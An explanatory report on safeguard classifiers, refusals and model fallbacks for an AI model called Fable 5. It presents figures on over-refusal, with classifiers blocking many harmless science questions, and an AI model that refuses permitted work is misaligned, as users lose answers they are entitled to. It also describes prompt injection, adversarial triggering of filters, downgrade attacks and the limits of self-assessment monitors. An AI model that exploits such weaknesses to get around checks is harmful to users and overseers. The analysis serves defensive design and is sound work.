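At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work. All the figures in the table date from around the June 2026 launch.

| Measured by | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with a fallback | Under 5% |
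| Artificial Analysis, a testing firm | Tasks in a broad set of tests that fell back | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Tasks refused | About 35% |
| Vals AI, a testing firm | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |

These figures combine harmless and harmful requests, so they are not false positive rates. They also measure different things. A session can contain many requests, and test questions include more advanced science than most conversations.

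One of Vals AI's results gives an idea of how many harmless questions the classifiers blocked. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. The difference of 37.62 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the test.

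The same change barely affected Vals AI's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. A company that checked only that index would have missed how badly refusals affected science questions.

The classifiers have changed several times since then. On June 12, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the US government restricted foreign access to it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

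The June figures for science are out of date because Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. Refusals are still common enough that AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, tells developers to expect "materially higher" refusal rates than with previous Claude models. This doesn't show how many of those refusals are mistakes.

### Why Anthropic charges for some refusals

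When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It now charges for such refusals in three categories: biology, building advanced language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says these were the categories with the fewest measured false positives as of September 2026, but it has not given a figure. Cybersecurity refusals made before any output remain free.

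Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone trying to get past a classifier may send thousands of versions of the same request, and without a charge the failed attempts would be free.

The charge is small for short requests. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 blocked attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. That may discourage a casual attacker, but it would hardly stop a well-funded group.

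Legitimate customers pay the same rates. If a customer submits 200,000 tokens of documents and the biology classifier blocks the request immediately, the refusal costs $2 at the launch price. An answer from the fallback model costs extra, although Anthropic gives a credit so that the customer doesn't pay twice to store the conversation for reuse. The customer would pay this bill even if an attacker had planted the text that caused the refusal.

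### Losing capability and losing protection

A fallback can reduce the user's capability, protection or both. The POODLE attack forced a browser onto SSL 3.0, where an attacker could steal the user's login cookie even though the page still worked normally. When Claude switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the answer may be worse, but the connection is just as secure.

Agents' Last Exam gives some idea of how much worse the fallback model performs. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without switching, it passed 22.8%, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On tasks where the classifiers switched some or all of the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. This last figure comes from different tasks, so the first two are better for comparing the models.

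Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might slightly reduce a user's protection against prompt injection, but the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's tests, the two models resisted malicious text about equally well when working as agents. The Fable model, however, had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection.

An outside partner of Anthropic found that Fable 5 resisted harmful cybersecurity requests better than any other model it tested, including Opus 4.8. Attackers still have little reason to force a switch to Opus 4.8, because they can select it directly and it lacks the abilities that led Anthropic to put stronger safeguards on Fable 5.

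Falling back to a weaker model can still reduce protection if the user relies on the model for security. Suppose a developer asks Fable 5 to review new code before adding it to a product, and text in one of the files triggers the cybersecurity classifier. Opus 4.8 then does the review and may miss a flaw that Fable 5 would have noticed. If the person who supplied the file also planted the flaw, the switch helps them much as a TLS downgrade helps an eavesdropper.

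This risk is limited because Fable 5's classifiers already aim to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. A request to search for such flaws would probably go to Opus 4.8 even without planted text. An attacker could have more effect on ordinary work that would otherwise stay on Fable 5, such as a general code review.

The switch to a weaker model fits the definition of a downgrade attack if someone's planted text causes it, since the user would otherwise have had the stronger model. TLS 1.3 protects against downgrades with a signed record of the handshake, but AI services have no obvious equivalent. The planted text is part of what the model reads, so even an accurate record of the conversation wouldn't show that anyone had interfered.

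Removing the weaker option, as browser makers did with SSL 3.0, doesn't work as well here either. If Anthropic removed the fallback to Opus but kept the classifiers, a flagged request would end in a refusal. In the GPQA test, users would have lost more than a third of the answers.

The notice is the clearest advantage over the old TLS fallback, but it helps only if somebody sees it. Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since updated its testing software to record the model behind each response. A company that runs Claude overnight without such a record might not notice a downgrade until the work turned out badly.

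### Whether anyone has used the fallback against other users

Neither company's published descriptions of model switching nor the coverage of the June dispute reports anyone deliberately forcing another user onto a weaker model. The closest documented cases involve refusals: the test string that stopped Claude when third parties planted it, and the weapons text that malware authors put in their files. The malware authors seem to have wanted AI tools to stop working on the file, so a switch to a model that could still analyse it would not have helped them.

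A deliberate downgrade would also be hard for the victim to recognise, because the same notice appears after an accidental false positive. The victim would probably blame an overcautious classifier. Anthropic could more easily notice a pattern, because it keeps all Fable 5 requests and replies for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests and to find false positives. If one document caused switches for hundreds of unrelated users, Anthropic might find the pattern in those records.

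## Designing degraded modes that resist manipulation

If one planted document pushes hundreds of users onto a weaker model, the classifier made a mistake, but the service also restricted whole conversations instead of just the document and left the restriction in place afterwards. Designers can limit the damage at any of the four parts of a safety mode: the detector, the rule that turns its output into an action, the restricted state, and the rule for returning to normal. Each option has drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of them against people who deliberately trigger the safety mode.

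### Testing a detector against deliberate false alarms

Besides the average false positive rate on ordinary requests, a developer needs to know the highest rate that a particular attacker can cause:

FPR_adversarial = max P(f(x ⊕ a) = 1), over every a in A

Here x is a harmless request, f is 1 when the detector flags it, and A is the set of additions the attacker could make, such as a paragraph on a web page the system will read. Testers can't try every addition, so the rate they measure is a minimum, and a more skilled attacker might push it higher.

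*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models that screen images and text together. In the paper's scenario, an attacker makes barely visible changes to ordinary photos and shares them publicly. When other people later upload one of these photos with a harmless request, the request is blocked. The models flagged almost none of the original photos but about 76% to 86% of the altered ones.

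The first figure makes the models look better than they are, because the team had already removed photos that one of the models flagged and replaced requests that caused false alarms. The attacker also needed full access to the screening model's parameters, which a company can keep private. Still, simple image processing did not help much. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, compressing the altered photos lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61%.

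An easier test uses harmless text that contains suspicious words. *NotInject* is a collection of such prompts, grouped by how many of these words they contain. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a screening model called Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none. A model that never flagged anything would get the same score, so developers also need to test for misses. Nobody tuned these prompts to cause false alarms, so the false-alarm rate under attack could be much higher.

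### A second check before a refusal

When Shi and colleagues tried the altered photos on the three models they weren't made for, those models flagged only 0.7% to 3.7% of them. A service could therefore require two different detectors to agree before it blocks a request. The team did not test photos designed to fool two models at once, so this defence might be weaker than it looks. Requiring agreement also lets more harmful requests through. If each detector catches 90% of them and their mistakes are independent, both detectors will flag only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

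*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that reduces this problem with a very sensitive first check and a better second check that decides whether each alarm is justified. The first check is a "linear probe", a small calculation on the internal values that Claude already produces as it writes. It needs almost no extra compute, so it can monitor every exchange. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens to keep one odd word from causing an alarm.

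If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores, and a high enough result means a refusal:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The team ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a "shadow" test, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so more than 99% of escalations would not have affected the user.

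The system needed about 40 times less computing than the team's baseline, which runs a Haiku-sized classifier on everything. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier would by itself reduce computing about 18-fold (1 ÷ 0.055), and other efficiency improvements account for the rest. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

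Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But the paper reports a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation on production traffic, so the new rate is only about a third lower than that.

The refusal rate and the amount of computation don't measure how well the system resists deliberate triggering, which few people attempt in ordinary traffic. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent over 1,700 hours on this system and found one serious way past it, but they were looking for attacks it missed rather than ways to trigger it. Anthropic argues that the model's internal values are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. That argument is also about jailbreaks, and planted text about weapons might well produce the internal values that the probe detects.

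The second stage also can't veto the first. If the probe scored a request 6 and the classifier scored it −2, where positive means harmful, the combined score would be 0.55 × 6 − 0.45 × 2 = 2.4. The system would lean towards refusal even though the better classifier had scored the request as harmless. A veto would protect users from the probe's false alarms, but it would also let through harmful requests that only the probe had caught. The team found that the two make fairly different mistakes on jailbreaks, which is why combining them improved security.

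### Keeping track of who wrote what

A detector can also use information about where text came from. A request for weapon instructions is much stronger evidence against the user if the user typed it than if it appears in a stranger's file.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes systems that classify inputs by their source instead of inspecting their content. In one design by Willison, a privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads that text but can return only values such as a date or a price. Other systems label each piece of data with its origin and check the label before a sensitive action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, gives CaMeL and Fides as examples.

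These systems are meant to stop untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. The same labels might also stop that text from causing a system to refuse a user's request, for example if a classifier counted weapons text in an uploaded file against the file rather than the user. This use is untested.

A guarantee based on labels holds only where the labels are tracked, and labels are hard to preserve. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents routinely summarise, paraphrase and translate what they read. Untrusted text can also affect an agent's choice of action without any of its words appearing in the result, or come back from memory in a later session.

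Strict labelling can create a new way to deny service. In some systems, a task that has used untrusted data stays untrusted, and the agent can't complete any later step that requires trusted data. An attacker could then stop the task with any outside document, without having to trigger a false positive. *APPA* (2026) proposes a way to recover, in which the agent inspects untrusted data in a confined side branch and the main task keeps its permissions. Asking a person to approve each step would also work, but *APPA* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests without checking them.

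### Restricting only the suspect item

Claude can end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse, a feature Anthropic introduced mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of AI models. The restriction on the user is narrow. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, the user can't send new messages in that conversation, but can edit an earlier message, start another chat immediately and open all previous chats.

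Stopping even one conversation may be too drastic for an assistant that reads many documents. Many prompt injection detectors end the whole interaction when they find a suspected injection, as *AgentVisor* (2026) notes. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) calls this an unintended denial of service in a system that answers from retrieved documents.

The alternative is to remove the suspect passage and keep the rest. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a tool that uses fixed rules to replace such passages with a harmless placeholder. When text addresses the agent directly, the tool removes everything from there to the end of the material it is checking. An attacker who put such text at the top of a web page could therefore make the user lose the whole page, but not the other pages.

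The rules match signs of prompt injection, such as forged messages and false claims that a payee's bank account has changed. Text about weapons that gives the agent no instructions might not match any rule but could still trigger a safety classifier. A language model could recognise a wider range of suspect passages, but it would be slower, and an attacker might trick it into keeping the wrong text.

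*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measures the share of users' tasks that an agent completes during an attack, which would expose an overreaction. An agent that stopped at every planted instruction would resist the attacks but complete none of those tasks. In the paper's tests, a tool that cleaned the material reaching the agent stopped attacks about as well as CaMeL did and let the agent complete more tasks. A filter that removed details from the agent's requests to its tools did worse on task completion because it sometimes cut information the task needed.

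### A missing verdict and a flag that doesn't block

If the software's only options are "allow" and "block", it has to treat a missing verdict as one or the other. A third option, "unresolved", lets it hold the item, try a different check or ask a person. The operator can also count how often verdicts are missing.

A failure at Anthropic shows why it is useful to count classifier verdicts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people used them. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. A daily comparison of the number of requests with the number of verdicts would have revealed the gap, unless the same setting had also turned off the count.

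A flag can also lead to a later review without changing what the user receives. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each reply, the system sends Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation may involve a harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason.

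With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as possibly harmful, and 94% of those that most urgently needed review. These figures measure agreement with another AI classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed.

A 1% false positive rate would be high for a system that blocks requests. If 1,000 of every million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag about 780 of those and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers can manage this by starting with the most urgent cases, but that doesn't help a user who has been wrongly refused.

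A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), says that users don't see the assessments, which add less than 2% to the computing needed. It also says that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what had been blocked and reword it. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team.

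Review without blocking prevents planted text from immediately denying anyone an answer, but it also lets a harmful answer go out before anybody checks it. An attacker might also try to get a company investigated by planting a document that many of its employees will open, producing a cluster of flags from one organisation. Reviewers would need to see that all the flags came from the same document.

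*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) describes another weakness of self-assessment, its loss of independence. The model reviewing the conversation is the same one that a clever prompt may have misled. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't override.

Reviewing conversations also requires someone to keep them. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public beta of a service for customers who don't let it retain their data, which flags misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). A customer may also be better able than Anthropic to recognise a strange document in its own files.

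### What a fallback should preserve

The history of TLS suggests that a fallback should be allowed to reduce what a system can do, but not weaken the protection people rely on. The designer first has to decide what that protection is. For an assistant with access to private files, it might be that no file leaves the company and no payment goes out without approval. The fallback model can write worse summaries, but its limits on files and payments should be at least as strict as the main model's. If the protection depends on the stronger model's skill, as in a security review, a weaker model's approval shouldn't count as a completed review.

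A fallback can also remove risky functions and keep the rest. A US government security control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, lists a "lockdown mode with limited user capabilities" as an alternative to locking an account completely. Similarly, an AI agent could keep reading and answering but lose the ability to send email until someone resolves the alarm.

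A system can let the user decide whether to switch models. CyberScoop reported that when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, users whose conversation a classifier had interrupted could continue it with Sonnet 4, a lower-risk model. Giving users this choice adds a step but makes an unnoticed downgrade less likely. It doesn't suit an agent that runs overnight with nobody there to choose.

Fallbacks and second checks also need limits on their use. Zhou and colleagues call for bounds on the resources that safety checks consume. A separate limit for each document or sender would stop one source from using up the capacity that everyone shares. In a cascade like Anthropic's, a planted text that raised the share of escalated traffic from 5.5% to 50% would give the second classifier about nine times as much work. However, a long but harmless document may also reach its limit.

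The system should tell the user that a fallback has happened and, if possible, which item caused it. A notice that names the file saves the user a long search, but it also helps attackers test their own files, as Anthropic's visible safeguards do.

### Lockouts and the way back to normal

The most experience with recovery comes from account lockout, because standards bodies have long recognised that outsiders can trigger it. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current digital identity guidance from the US standards institute NIST, allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one login method on an account. The service must then disable that method, and the owner has to register it again.

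NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses as a compromise between the risk of a correct guess and the need for account recovery. With 100 guesses, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code. A limit of five would reduce this to 1 in 200,000, but would lock out many more people who had mistyped.

A higher limit on failed logins does little to stop someone who wants to lock the owner out, since a program can enter 100 wrong passwords almost as easily as five. NIST therefore allows services to use additional techniques to make such lockouts less likely. It also advises them to ignore earlier failures once the owner has logged in.

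A user of ARIN, the registry that manages internet addresses in North America, asked it to adopt this advice. ARIN's website locked accounts after five failed logins, which the user called a "fairly trivial denial of service attack". The user suggested a higher limit, along with either a test that is hard for automated programs or a longer wait after each failure.

Another US security requirement, CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, lets organisations choose between a timed lock, a lock that an administrator must release, a delay before the next attempt, and a notice to an administrator. Its guidance says that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of the risk of denial of service. MITRE's *Brute Force Mitigation*, a page since retired, warns that too strict a policy could lock every account permanently.

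| Way back | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a fixed time | Trigger the lock again when it ends | Password guessing can resume after each lock |
| Prove identity another way | Try to steal or misuse the second proof | Owners who have lost the second proof stay locked out |
| Ask a person to release the lock | Pose as the owner or flood staff with cases | Delay and staff time |

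An attacker can keep renewing a timed lock. If five failures lock an account for 15 minutes, about 480 wrong passwords a day will keep it locked. Letting the owner unlock the account by proving their identity works better against such an attacker, because the owner can get in while the attack continues. *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits*, from the security company Casco, suggests emailing the owner a secure link that bypasses the lock.

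Attackers can also exploit requests for proof. In an "authentication fatigue" attack, someone keeps sending approval requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts methods in which the owner only compares two codes and approves. The owner has to transfer a code from one device to the other, which takes more effort but makes it harder to approve a request absent-mindedly.

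Another approach is to block the internet address that the failed attempts come from. A mailing-list post from InCommon (2013), an identity service for American universities, suggests counting all failures from an address, no matter which accounts they target. This would have protected the eBay bidder, since the rival would have blocked only themselves.

But many people can share one address, for example in an office or a university. One person there could enter wrong passwords until the service blocked everyone else. Address blocks also fail against attackers with many addresses. Casco cites an attack that made 107.9 million login attempts from 91.3 million addresses, an average of about 1.2 per address.

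A time limit on the restriction is less useful for an AI system that has read a planted document, because the text will still be there when the time is up. It makes more sense to lift the restriction when someone removes or approves the document. The reviewer should be able to see the flagged passage, or they may approve the document out of habit.

### A design for an assistant that reads documents

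An imaginary insurance company could combine these choices in an assistant that reads documents from customers, garages and doctors, answers employees' questions about them, and can send emails. An employee asks it to compare 40 repair estimates, and estimate 17 contains planted text about weapons. Researchers and companies have described the ideas in the design below separately, but nobody has tested them together.

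The assistant records who sent each estimate and checks each one separately with a detector that needs little computing. When estimate 17 causes an alarm, a more capable detector checks it. If that detector also flags it or gives no verdict, the assistant withholds only that estimate. Checking files separately protects less well against harmful requests split between them. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had beaten older classifiers by scattering pieces of a request through a body of code. The assistant therefore also checks its finished answer together with the employee's question, which takes more time and computing.

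The employee gets a comparison of the other 39 estimates and a notice that the assistant has not read number 17. If the employee asked which estimates show no sign of fraud, the assistant must leave number 17 off the list. The drawback is that a rival who managed to alter a garage's estimate could keep it out of the comparison until an employee looked at it.

A second model then tries to read estimate 17 within a fixed limit on time and tokens and without access to email or other files. It can only fill in a form with the price, the parts and the date. The form keeps planted text away from the main assistant, but has no room for the garage's explanation of an unusually high price. The second model may also refuse because of the weapons text, in which case a person has to review the estimate.

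An employee who opens the estimate can delete the planted paragraph or enter the price by hand, and the assistant then uses it normally. Flags caused by outside documents don't count towards suspending an employee's account. This protects employees from strangers, but a dishonest employee could put a harmful request in a file and blame the sender. The check on the finished answer may catch this. A later review of the logs may also catch it, but by then the employee may have the answer.

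Human review also limits how many documents the design can handle. If the company receives 10,000 documents a day, the first detector flags 5% of them, and the second confirms one in 20 of those flags, then 25 documents a day need a person. At two minutes each, that is 50 minutes of work. An attacker who sends 1,000 documents that both detectors flag adds about 33 hours. An employee can deal with them together if they all come from one sender, but if they come from 1,000 senders, the company has to pay for more reviewers, leave genuine documents waiting in the same queue, or accept more risk by relaxing the checks.
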